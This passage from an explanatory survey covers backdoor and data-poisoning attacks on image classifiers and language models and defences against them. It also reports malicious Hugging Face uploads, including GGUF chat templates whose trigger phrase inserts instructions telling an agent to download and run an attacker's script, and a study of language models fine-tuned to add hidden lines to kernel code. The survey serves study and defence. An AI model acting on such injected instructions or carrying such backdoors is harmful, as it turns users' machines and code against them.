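The success rates in the last column need to be judged together with the number of targets, since 80.1% with a thousand targets is a greater achievement than 91.3% with two. The same poisoning rate also gives different numbers of poisoned pictures on different datasets. A rate of 0.16% means 2,000 poisoned pictures on ImageNet-1K but only 80 on CIFAR-10. Marksman's triggers are almost invisible, while the black and white codes are conspicuous. Unlike Schneider and colleagues' attacker, though, Marksman's attacker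 controlled the training in this test.

Comparisons within a single paper are fairer, but how fair depends on how carefully the researchers reimplemented the competing attacks. Hou and colleagues could not get the code for One-to-N, so they wrote their own version and warn that its settings may differ from the original. Doan and colleagues had to create multi-target versions of three single-target attacks. Their warping version succeeded only 30.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, but they chose the warps for each class at random, and a more careful choice might have worked better.

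*IU* compares its attack only with the blended version of Schneider and colleagues' attack, which spreads the code over the whole picture. At 0.16% poisoning, that version succeeded 0.4% of the time, against 72.0% for *IU*. The original version with black and white squares reached 80.1% at the same rate and also outperformed *IU* at 0.39% and 0.62%. The evidence shows that *IU* is harder to see, but not that it is more effective. The two attacks also used codes of different lengths, 50 bits and 30 bits, and *IU*'s own success rate rose with the length of its code.

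### Would the triggers work on an honest model?

Marksman and *IU* both adjust their triggers until a model gives the wrong label, so these triggers may partly work as adversarial examples, like the ones that Eggen and colleagues computed.

The question matters much less for the other attacks. Miah and colleagues' noise is random, so there is no reason to expect a model without a backdoor to classify a noisy aeroplane as a bird at one noise strength and a cat at another. Schneider and colleagues did not adjust their black and white squares to fool a model either. When they poisoned too few pictures, the attack hardly ever worked, which suggests that the squares have almost no effect by themselves.

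Doan and colleagues suspect that Marksman's generator learns something close to adversarial examples, and think this may be why its triggers still work when used to poison a different classifier's data. They also report that the success rate drops to zero at a setting that leaves the classifier unpoisoned. This would be strong evidence that the backdoor is necessary, but they mention it only in one sentence about tuning and do not say how they trained the generator in that case. A generator trained against an unpoisoned classifier would probably succeed at least some of the time. A more informative test would apply the finished triggers that worked on the second classifier to an unpoisoned model with the same architecture.

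*IU* reports no test on an honest model either, but the success rate at its lowest poisoning rate should be an upper limit on what the patterns can do alone. The patterns are the same at each rate, and extra poisoned pictures should not make them less effective.

| User's model | 0.16% poisoning | 0.39% | 0.62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.0% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 79.4% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
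| Vision transformer | 5.1% | 57.7% | 75.4% |

On the vision transformer, the patterns can account for at most 5.1 percentage points, so the backdoor contributes at least 70 of the 75.4 points at the highest poisoning rate. On the ResNet-18, the limit is 72.0%, which is too high to show how much the backdoor contributes. The patterns are also most likely to work without a backdoor on the ResNet-18, because the attacker computed them to fool another ResNet-18 trained on the same pictures.

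Hou and colleagues' definition requires that an honest model still recognise a poisoned picture correctly. They report no figure for this, but the changes to the picture are very small, about 1.3 levels per pixel value on average with five targets. The weak result without the recovery network also suggests that matching features alone does not fool a classifier. They could easily have tested this requirement directly, since they had already trained honest models to measure clean accuracy.

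### Changing several labels at once

A multi-label classifier can give a picture several labels, such as "car", "person" and "traffic light" for a street scene. It makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label, so K labels allow 2ᴷ possible answers. With 20 labels, that is more than a million.

"Multiple targets" has another meaning here. A single trigger can change several labels in the same answer. If S is the correct set of labels, A the set the attacker wants to add and R the set they want to remove, the goal is

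f(x) = S and f(T(x)) = (S ∪ A) \ R

For example, a sticker might make the model remove the label "person" and add "bicycle". The attacker changes two labels but still can't choose which ones at the time of the attack, because the sticker always causes the same two changes.

The wording in some papers can blur this distinction. Salem and colleagues carry out a multi-target attack on an ordinary face classifier, but they describe its task as a "multiple label classification task". The model picks exactly one of eight classes, the same eight as in Nguyen and Tran's experiment, and the attacker chooses the target from among them.

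Multi-label data also allows a different kind of label-only poisoning, known as a clean-image backdoor. The trigger is a combination of objects that already occurs in some pictures. An attacker might find every training picture labelled with "car", "person" and "traffic light" and delete the "person" label. A model trained on this data may learn to overlook people whenever all three appear together. This attacker needs only the existing labels to choose which pictures to relabel, whereas the attacker in FLIP searches for pictures that imitate the effect of an artificial trigger.

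If a share q of all pictures contains the chosen combination, the attacker can poison at most a share q of the training set, and the backdoor will also affect about a share q of ordinary pictures after deployment. A more common combination gives the model more examples to learn from, but also causes the model to make more mistakes that users can see.

Average accuracy can hide those mistakes. Suppose a model decides on 80 labels per picture and 5% of pictures contain the combination. If the model misses one label in each of those pictures, only 1 in 1,600 of its decisions changes, or 0.06%. A user who checked each label separately would have a better chance of noticing. If the missed label is "person" and people appear in 20% of the pictures, the model would miss them in a quarter of those pictures.

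## Detecting and removing a backdoor in a downloaded dataset or model

Some defences examine a dataset before or during training, some examine a finished model, and others check inputs after deployment. A user's options depend on whether they have the dataset, the model or both.

Every method relies on a difference between triggered and ordinary inputs. For many methods, the difference is clear only when the trigger sends every input to the same target label, and an attacker can set up the backdoor differently.

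### Outliers in a dataset

Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to some pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The bird class now contains many pictures of birds and a few of planes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that the two groups overlap too much to separate by their pixels. But a network trained on the data learns to respond strongly to the trigger, so the groups are further apart in its internal features.

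The user therefore starts by training a network on the suspect dataset. For each label, they record the features R(xᵢ) of every example, subtract the class average R̄, and find the direction v in which the features vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The user deletes the highest-scoring examples from every class and trains a new network on the rest. The number deleted from each class is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the user has to guess. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the user would delete 3,750 pictures, at least 3,500 of them genuine.

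In tests on CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures were enough for the attack to succeed about 90% of the time. After the deletions and retraining, the attack's success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their average features is at least

6σ² / ε

where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. At 1%, they have to be about 24σ apart. This is a sufficient condition, so the method may also work with less separation.

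The method examines each class separately, so it does not assume a single target label. But if an attacker spreads the same number of poisoned examples over ten target classes instead of one, each class contains a tenth as many, and the required distance grows by a factor of about 3.2.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned pictures have much the same features as genuine pictures of the target class. In each test, 100 of the 800 pictures in that class were poisoned. The experimenters ran a detection defence on only that class and set it to flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of classes, the defence found no poisoned pictures, although 135 pictures picked at random would have included about 17. In the best case, it found almost half of the poisoned pictures.

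A network may also learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones. In anti-backdoor learning, a method from 2021, the user trains the network briefly and sets aside the examples with the lowest loss, typically 1% of the dataset. They continue training, then adjust the weights to raise the loss on those examples, so that the network unlearns the link between the trigger and the target label.

This method needs no clean data, but it works only if the backdoor is easier to learn than the real classes. That difference shrinks as the number of target labels grows, and the user would then set aside mostly ordinary pictures.

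### Auditing the labels

FLIP changes only labels, so a user who searches the training pictures for a trigger will find nothing. In October 2026, Dey and Islam compared several ways to find the false labels. They argue that methods such as spectral signatures have a basic weakness here, because they take their features from a network that has already learned to fit those labels.

To test this, they ran the same check with different features. For each picture, it counts how many of the 20 pictures with the most similar features have a different label. They measured how well the check worked by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen false label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

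When the attack relabelled dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained on unlabelled pictures. It scored 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels, so the false labels had spoiled the features, not the network's design.

The audit that did best in their main tests compares each picture with the average picture of each class. The user runs every picture through DINOv2 to get its features fᵢ, and averages these over all pictures labelled c to get μ_c. To limit the influence of mislabelled pictures, they drop the fifth of each class that lies furthest from the average and calculate it again. The suspicion score is

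p(i) = max_c ⟨fᵢ, μ_c⟩ − ⟨fᵢ, μ_ỹ⟩

where the angle brackets measure similarity and ỹ is the picture's label in the dataset. The score is zero if the picture resembles its own class at least as much as any other. The user deletes the pictures with high scores and trains on the rest. They need no labels that they know to be correct, and the audit makes no assumption about the number of target labels.

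Dey and Islam compared this audit with SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures that Jha and colleagues had recommended as a defense against FLIP. The attacks changed 1,500 of 50,000 labels.

| Attack | Defence | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Trucks as deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
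| Trucks as deer | Label audit | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dogs as cats | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dogs as cats | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dogs as cats | Label audit | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

The audit removed the truck attack completely, but only part of the dog attack, probably because some dogs look a lot like cats. The dog attack still had a success rate of 24.3%, about 18 points above the honest model's rate of 6.1%, and that difference comes from the backdoor. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs that could be labelled "cat" and still match the labels of at least half of their neighbours, but no truck could pass as a deer by the same test. The audit also left a success rate of about 24% on two other pairs of similar classes.

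The audit deletes far less clean data than the other two methods. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, a user would lose 69 correctly labelled pictures with the audit, 8,555 with SPECTRE and 11,145 with spectral signatures.

A good detection score does not guarantee a safe model. On the dog attack, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit (0.959 against 0.951). But when both methods deleted the same number of pictures, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time with Confident Learning, against 25.7% with the audit. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while the user deletes only the pictures at the top.

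Dey and Islam also tested an attacker who knows about the audit and picks which labels to change so as to avoid it. The audit then found only 1.4% of the false labels. But avoiding the audit leaves the attacker fewer labels to change, and after the user deleted 5% of the data, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time, about as often as the ordinary attack did after an audit.

These experiments used one dataset, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 is also unusually well suited to CIFAR-10, whose images it can classify with 96.3% accuracy by comparing neighbours. It might do much worse on medical scans or satellite images. Auditing labels cannot detect clean-label poisoning.

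### Reconstructing a trigger from a model

A user who has only the model can search for a trigger that would work on it. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, does this for each label in turn. For label t, it looks for a mask m and a pattern δ that make this sum small over a set of clean pictures:

Σᵢ L(f((1 − m) ⊙ xᵢ + m ⊙ δ), t) + λ‖m‖₁

The first part is low when the patch makes the model output label t. The second part is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels the patch covers. The search therefore returns the smallest patch it can find that makes the model label most pictures as t.

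In a model without a backdoor, such a patch usually has to be large to outweigh the content of the picture. If the model has a backdoor with target label t, a patch about as small as the attacker's trigger is enough for t. The user therefore looks for a label with an unusually small patch.

Suppose that a model has ten labels and the reconstructed patches have sizes 90, 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 101, 99 and 20. The median is 98.5. The distances from the median are 8.5, 3.5, 1.5, 3.5, 0.5, 6.5, 1.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 78.5, and the median of these distances is 3. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, and gives about 4.45. The anomaly index of the last label is then

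|20 − 98.5| / 4.45 ≈ 17.6

which is far above the usual cut-off of 2. The next smallest patch, with a size of 90, has an index of 1.9 and just escapes suspicion. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the last label would score only about 3, because the outlier itself inflates the standard deviation. No value among ten can score higher than 3 on that scale.

Once the user has found a suspicious label, they can add the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the model on these pictures. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

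The outlier test assumes that most labels are not targets. If an attacker gives each of the ten labels its own small trigger, the patch sizes might be 20, 22, 19, 21, 18, 23, 20, 21, 19 and 22. The largest index is then 1.1, so no label stands out even though every patch is tiny.

An all-to-all attack also defeats the test. Its trigger sends each class to a different label, so it does not provide a small patch that sends every picture to the same label. The patches can stay large for all ten labels, as in a clean model. When Wang, Tian and colleagues ran the search on CIFAR-10 models, the target's patch was clearly the smallest in the all-to-one attack, but patch sizes were similar across labels whenever there was more than one target.

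The search is also slow because it has to start again for each label. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a model with 250 classes at more than eight days. If a backdoor stays dormant until the user adapts the model, there may be no small trigger to find before then, so it makes sense to repeat the search on the adapted model.

### Pruning

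Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The user runs clean pictures through the model and removes the neurons that hardly respond. The idea is that some of these neurons respond to the trigger, like the ones that Gu and colleagues found in their traffic-sign network. The user then fine-tunes the model on clean pictures to restore any lost accuracy.

Fine-pruning makes no direct assumption about the target label, but it assumes that some neurons serve mainly the backdoor. This assumption is doubtful when the target label depends on the true class, because the model can recognise that class with the same neurons it uses on clean pictures.

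### Testing inputs after deployment

STRIP, another method from 2019, checks each input when it reaches the deployed model. The user mixes the incoming picture with a number of clean pictures, one at a time, and records the model's class probabilities for each mixture. They then calculate the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σ_c pₙ(c) log₂ pₙ(c)

where pₙ(c) is the probability of class c for the n-th of N mixtures.

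If a stop sign is mixed with a picture of a dog, a model without a backdoor should spread its probability over several labels. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, have an entropy of about 1.5 bits. A strong trigger still shows in the mixture, so a backdoored model might keep giving the target label a probability of 0.99, with an entropy of only about 0.08 bits. The user chooses an entropy threshold by testing clean pictures and rejects inputs that fall below it.

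The user needs some clean pictures and the model's probabilities, but not its weights. The backdoor stays in the model, so the check has to run on every input. A faint trigger may also disappear in the mixture.

STRIP relies on the trigger forcing the same label whatever else is in the picture. In an all-to-all attack, the target label depends on the class the model recognises, which can change when another picture is mixed in. The model's predictions then vary much as they would for a benign input. STRIP can still work against an attack with several target labels if each has its own trigger, because each trigger always produces the same label.

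SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC test for the same stability in other ways. SCALE-UP multiplies the input's pixel values, and IBD-PSC amplifies some of the network's parameters. In both cases, an input is suspicious if its predicted label stays the same.

### Six defences against several targets

*Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* compares six defences on CIFAR-10 models with a white-square trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%. Besides the methods above, the comparison includes The Victim and the Beneficiary, which also relies on models learning poisoned examples quickly. Wang, Tian and colleagues used the two input tests, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, to pick out 1% of the training examples, and then made the model unlearn them. The table gives the attack success rate (%), averaged over five runs, for different numbers of target labels.

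| Defence | 1 target | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 2.0 | 86.0 | 78.4 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| The Victim and the Beneficiary | 0.7 | 4.6 | 58.9 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6 | 5.9 | 43.0 | 51.6 | 72.5 |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1 | 46.6 | 53.9 | 68.8 | 73.3 |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.0 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.3 | 79.3 | 71.5 | 47.1 | 5.8 |

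All six defences cut the attack's success rate to 12.1% or less when it used one target label, but five of them left it above 70% when it used ten. Neural Cleanse had almost no effect against two or more target labels, because it found no outlier and so had nothing to remove.

Fine-pruning is the exception, reducing the success rate to 5.8% with ten targets but leaving it at 47% to 79% with two to eight. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for ten targets and 40 for eight. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that pruning should struggle whenever the target depends on the class, but that does not explain why it worked so well when every class had its own target.

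At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, anti-backdoor learning reduced the attack's success rate to below 4% for two, five, eight and ten targets. Attackers who want to get past this defence with many targets may therefore have to poison more of the dataset, which makes the attack easier to find in other ways.

Defenses can still work against some attacks that use several target labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues also tested One-to-N, in which the strength of the patch selects the target label. IBD-PSC kept the attack's success rate below 40% for every number of targets they tried, probably because each patch still selects one label regardless of the image.

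### Honest models with triggers

Trigger reconstruction can raise false alarms because small patches can also make models without a planted backdoor misclassify most pictures. In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 models from trusted sources for the kinds of trigger that attackers use. They found 315 working triggers, with at least one in every model.

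One natural trigger worked on a standard image classifier from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. It was a patch that covered 0.9% of the picture and made the model give the same wrong label to 93.8% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. A trigger that an attacker had planted in another ImageNet model was larger, covering 4.6% of the picture.

A user who found this patch with Neural Cleanse could easily conclude that the model had a backdoor. A digital signature on the file would not show whether it did, since a signature can identify the publisher but not what they did in training. The patch is a weakness whether or not the publisher planted it, because an attacker who discovers it can use it.

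Yu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged 14% of 210 clean models as backdoored, though they did not determine how many of these false alarms came from natural triggers. They report that it caught 45% of 1,200 backdoored models, but their separate figures for the four datasets work out to 58%. One of the numbers must be wrong, and Neural Cleanse missed a large share whichever is right. It caught every backdoored model trained on handwritten digits, where the triggers were simple patches.

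### Other triggers after a repair

Defenders usually judge a repair by testing the original trigger again. In March 2026, Abad and colleagues showed that this test can make a repair look more effective than it is. They repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two fine-tuning methods, NAD and BAN. NAD trains the model to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean model does. BAN disturbs the model's neurons during fine-tuning, because backdoor neurons tend to push a disturbed model towards the target label.

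After these repairs, the original trigger succeeded 7% to 21% of the time. Abad and colleagues then calculated a new change for each picture, altering pixel values by up to 32 of 255 levels. They looked for changes that made the target label more likely and moved the model's features in the same direction as the original trigger had. These changes succeeded 63% to 87% of the time.

The attacker needs access to the model's weights and has to compute each of these changes separately, which makes them less convenient than a sticker that works on every sign. A model without a backdoor would probably also give many wrong answers after changes this large. The success rates therefore do not measure how much of the backdoor survived the repair, but they are reason to treat a low success rate for the original trigger as weak evidence that the model is safe.

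Abad and colleagues also tried to teach models to ignore the new changes by fine-tuning on the altered pictures with their correct labels. This mostly failed on CIFAR-10, where the changes still worked more than 95% of the time in models with a patch, blended or warped trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors provably cannot be found by any efficient test. One example is the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. To distinguish the backdoored model from the original by comparing their answers, a test would have to find an input that contains a valid signature. An efficient test would therefore be an efficient way to forge signatures, so no such test exists if signatures can't be forged efficiently.

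This proof does not cover users who read the weights, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result that does, for a simpler type of model in which the first layer has random weights and only the last layer is trained. The attacker creates the backdoor by drawing the random weights from a slightly different distribution. If a certain mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, nobody can efficiently distinguish these weights from honestly drawn ones, even with the whole model and all the training data.

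These results rule out a scanner that can efficiently certify any model as free of backdoors. Ordinary backdoors can still be detected, because a model that has learned to respond to a trigger such as a white square usually shows signs of it, as the all-to-one results above illustrate.

### Two methods from 2026

Zhu and colleagues used their finding about shortcuts to design a defence for people who train on a downloaded dataset. The user trains the main network together with a shallow shortcut, then discards the shortcut, which ideally removes the backdoor too.

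During training, the combined prediction is

P(x) = w_o P_o(x) + w_h P_h(x), with w_o = E_o / (E_o + E_h) and w_h = 1 − w_o

where o stands for the main network, h for the shortcut, and E for the entropy of each one's prediction. The less certain of the two gets more weight, so the main network can still learn any ordinary pictures that the shortcut learned first. Extra terms in the loss push the two to use different features and give different answers. These terms are essential. In tests with five attacks, the average success rate was 90.8% without them and 0.5% with them.

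Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues' defence cut the success rate from an average of 93.2% to about 1% or less for each attack. Average clean accuracy fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. When the dataset had no poisoned examples, clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.4%. Of the other defences, PDB lowered the success rate the most, to an average of 1.2%, but it requires a tenth of the training data to be known to be clean. Zhu and colleagues' defence needs no clean data, but it made training take 27% longer than usual.

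Six of the ten attacks were dirty-label and four were clean-label, and all had a single target label. Zhu and colleagues also designed three attacks against their own defence, and none succeeded more than 1.9% of the time. They did not test all-to-all attacks, which could be harder to trap because a shallow shortcut would have to recognise the true class as well as the trigger.

For finished models, Yu and colleagues developed DFBScanner, which examines only the last layer. That layer computes the score of class i as

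zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

where f(x) stands for the features from the earlier layers, wᵢ for the weights of the class, and bᵢ for a constant called the bias. To make triggered pictures score highest for the target class, training often gives that class unusual weights or an unusual bias. DFBScanner calculates up to 62 statistics for each class, such as the average weight and the size of the bias, and combines them into one anomaly score per class. It then compares the model's list of scores with the average list for clean models and flags the model if the two are too different.

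| Test set | Backdoored models | Clean models | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set | 1,200 | 210 | 97.2% | 0.95% |
| Full set | 4,320 | 382 | 97.2% | 4.2% |

A scan takes about a thousandth of a second and needs no images. But Yu and colleagues first tuned the scanner on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, with separate settings for each combination of dataset and architecture. A user with an unfamiliar model may have no such set of models for tuning. In a smaller test without one, the scanner compared the models in a collection with one another. It found nearly all of the few backdoored ones, with at most one false alarm per dataset.

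The models in the table came from ten all-to-one attacks, most of them with 10% of the training data poisoned. In separate tests, the scanner also detected all 120 models with all-to-all backdoors. It can detect these because it compares the whole model with clean ones, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one label that differs from the rest. The scanner also detected all 64 models with a backdoor that an attacker inserted by editing the weights directly.

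DFBScanner's detection rate varies with the type of network. On CIFAR-10, it detected every backdoored ResNet-18 but only 66% of backdoored small six-layer convolutional networks. On Tiny-ImageNet, it detected 97% of backdoored vision transformers, which is encouraging because Karayalçin and colleagues report that existing defences work much less well on vision transformers than on convolutional networks.

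When few models have backdoors, even a low rate of false alarms can make most alarms false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models in a repository have backdoors. At its rates on the full test set, DFBScanner would flag about 97 of them and about 415 clean models, so about four out of five alarms would be false. A repository could use the scan to choose models for closer inspection, but not to accuse publishers.

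The scanner is also much weaker against attackers who know how it works. When Yu and colleagues trained backdoored models to evade it, the more effective of their two approaches reduced the detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. It also lowered clean accuracy by two to three points and attack success by eight to nine points.

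## Checking the publisher: incidents, signatures and provenance

A car company that buys a traffic-sign classifier knows who the supplier is and has a contract with them. If the classifier reads stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed limits, the company can demand an explanation or sue. Yin and colleagues give this as a reason for studying attackers who only poison data. They argue that very few parties have access to a customer's model, so the customer could easily identify the culprit and hold them to account.

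That argument does not apply to a model on a public repository, where the publisher may have opened an account only last week. If users find the backdoor, the attacker loses the account and can open another. Even a contract deters a supplier only if the supplier thinks the customer might discover the backdoor.

Users who cannot identify a publisher tend to judge it by the account's name, the number of downloads and the quality of the documentation, all of which an attacker can fake. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that the security company JFrog uncovered at the end of November 2026. The attackers used 175 Hugging Face accounts to publish 3,501 pages, which led visitors through GitHub to a program that stole passwords. Their GitHub accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars (the site's equivalent of likes),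 roughly 200 per repository. Most of the Hugging Face accounts dated from the previous year, so an account's age is also weak evidence that it is safe. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expected each batch of pages to last only a couple of days and prepared the next batch in advance.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. Within weeks, a copy appeared on Hugging Face under the account "Open-OSS". According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. They added an instruction to run a script that downloaded a password-stealing program onto Windows computers. Models with a new architecture often need code from their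 publisher to run, so such an instruction is not unusual.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers, so the download count is a poor guide to how many people ran the script. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the repository and that investigators found six more repositories with a similar script, all under one other account.

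The password stealer was ordinary malware and would have worked just as well if the repository had contained no model at all.

A later case looks more like a backdoor. On 26 November 2026, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that all five were language models in GGUF, a file format for running models on a personal computer. The attackers had altered each file's chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads.

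In three of the models, a certain phrase in the user's message made the template insert a false instruction to download and run the attacker's script if the model was working as an agent. In the other two, the attackers had hidden a program at the end of the file, in a part that model-loading software does not read. The program could control the victim's computer. After uploading these files, the attackers changed the templates so that the model began its answers by asking the user to run a command, which would have started the hidden program.

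The trigger phrase works much like the triggers in earlier sections, but the model was not trained to respond to it. Its weights are ordinary, and Düzgün's tool can rebuild a clean file without changing them. The tool looks for suspicious templates and hidden data, so its scan of 3.27 million models could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, though one person may download a model several times. 黃浩晉 (2026) reported for the Hong Kong news site HK01 that downloads had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed all five on 29 November, and that two newly registered accounts had published them.

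The Next Web (2026) reports a much higher count. The security company Protect AI had examined more than four million models for Hugging Face and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3% of the models, compared with Düzgün's one in 650,000. The two figures measure different things, since an issue can be suspicious without being an attack. Some files that do contain attack code may also be security researchers' tests, since *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that many flagged models seemed to come from a South Korean research network.

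File scanners can also miss malicious code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major model repository with built-in scanners. *Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* (heise online) describes two models with malicious code that those scanners had not marked as unsafe. A warning does not always prevent downloads. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model whose files collected information from the user's computer and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe when Ali reported it, but anyone could still download it.

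### Has anyone found a learned backdoor in the wild?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious publisher uploading a model with a learned backdoor for others to use, though a few cases come close.

The strongest candidate for a real incident comes from *CLIBE* (2024), which introduces a method for finding backdoors in text models. The researchers scanned 49 language models from Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads a month, and the method flagged three. Two of these made few mistakes when the researchers tried several kinds of trigger. The third, which classifies comments as toxic or harmless, misclassified 96% of the texts with one kind of trigger. It had more than 190,000 downloads in the month before the test.

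The three alarms are weak evidence by themselves. In the paper's tests on clean models, the false alarm rate reached 7.5% for some combinations of data and model, which would give three or four false alarms among 49 clean models. The 96% figure is harder to dismiss, but Tao and colleagues found that clean models can also respond strongly to triggers. *CLIBE* presents the backdoor as a hypothesis. The researchers told Hugging Face, which thanked them and suggested discussing the model on its forum.

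CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a language model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when the request contained certain politically sensitive words unrelated to the programming task. This is trigger-like behaviour in a widely used model with a known publisher. But training a model to treat some topics differently could unintentionally affect the code it writes, so the behaviour does not show that DeepSeek intended it.

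Researchers have also uploaded altered models as demonstrations. One of these, PoisonGPT, looked like a genuine model on a public repository but gave false information. Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, cites it as proof that such attacks have "already happened in the wild". PoisonGPT shows that a repository will accept such a model, but the researchers uploaded it to make a point about security.

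Mada's own experiment suggests that cost does not hold attackers back. He fine-tuned five published models from four companies to add a harmless extra line whenever they repaired code from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The models added the line in all 613 tests on kernel code and in none of the 328 tests on other code. They also made the correct repair each time. Training took 14 minutes to a few hours per model and cost about $30.

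Attackers may have easier options. A password stealer works as soon as someone runs it, whereas a backdoor in an image classifier is useless until the attacker can show the deployed model a trigger. Agents that run commands make learned backdoors more attractive, because a date can serve as the trigger and the attacker doesn't have to send the model anything. Such backdoors may also exist undetected, since the large scans only examine files and *CLIBE* tested 49 of the more than 800,000 models then on Hugging Face.

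### Checking that the file is the right one

A cryptographic hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. The publisher posts the file's hash, and the user calculates the hash of the downloaded copy and compares the two. With SHA-256, a common method with 2²⁵⁶ possible results, nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash.

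In the expanded 2019 version of *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues examined how two sources of pretrained models, one of them the Caffe Model Zoo, used hashes. The Zoo linked to 27 description pages on GitHub, and 20 of them gave no hash. One popular model, whose page had 63 stars and 25 comments, had a hash that didn't match the file. None of the comments mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guess that the publisher updated the file and forgot to update the hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly but failed on 22 of the 27 models, so most users probably downloaded the files by hand.

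Keras, another software framework, listed a hash for each model and downloaded the weights automatically. Gu and colleagues replaced one of the hashes with zeros, and Keras loaded the model anyway because a bug had stopped it from comparing the hashes. An attacker who broke into the server hosting the weights, or intercepted an unencrypted download, could have substituted a backdoored model without Keras showing an error.

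A hash helps only if the user gets it from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. If the file and the hash are on the same server, an intruder can replace both. An impersonator can post a correct hash of a malicious file. The script in the fake Privacy Filter had a function that was named as if it checked the files' integrity but actually fetched the attacker's command from another website. The attacker could change that command without changing the repository's files or their hashes.

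Hashes also help users notice updates. In the November 2026 case, a user who had kept the first version's hash would have seen that the file later changed, but not what the change did.

### Checking who released it

A digital signature connects the hash to a key. The publisher has a private key, which they keep secret, and a public key, which anyone can use. They sign the hash with the private key, and the user checks the signature s with the public one:

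s = Sign(k_private, h) and Verify(k_public, h, s) = valid

Without the private key, nobody can feasibly make a valid signature for a different file. But the user still has to know who owns the public key used to check the signature. An impersonator can create a pair of keys, label them "OpenAI" and sign a malicious file with the private one. That signature will be valid, so checking it is useful only if something ties the public key to the real OpenAI.

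The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models in April 2025. The tool lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list, so one signature covers the weights, the settings and any code. Publishers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in to an existing account, such as an email account, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where an organisation can look for signatures someone else made in its name.

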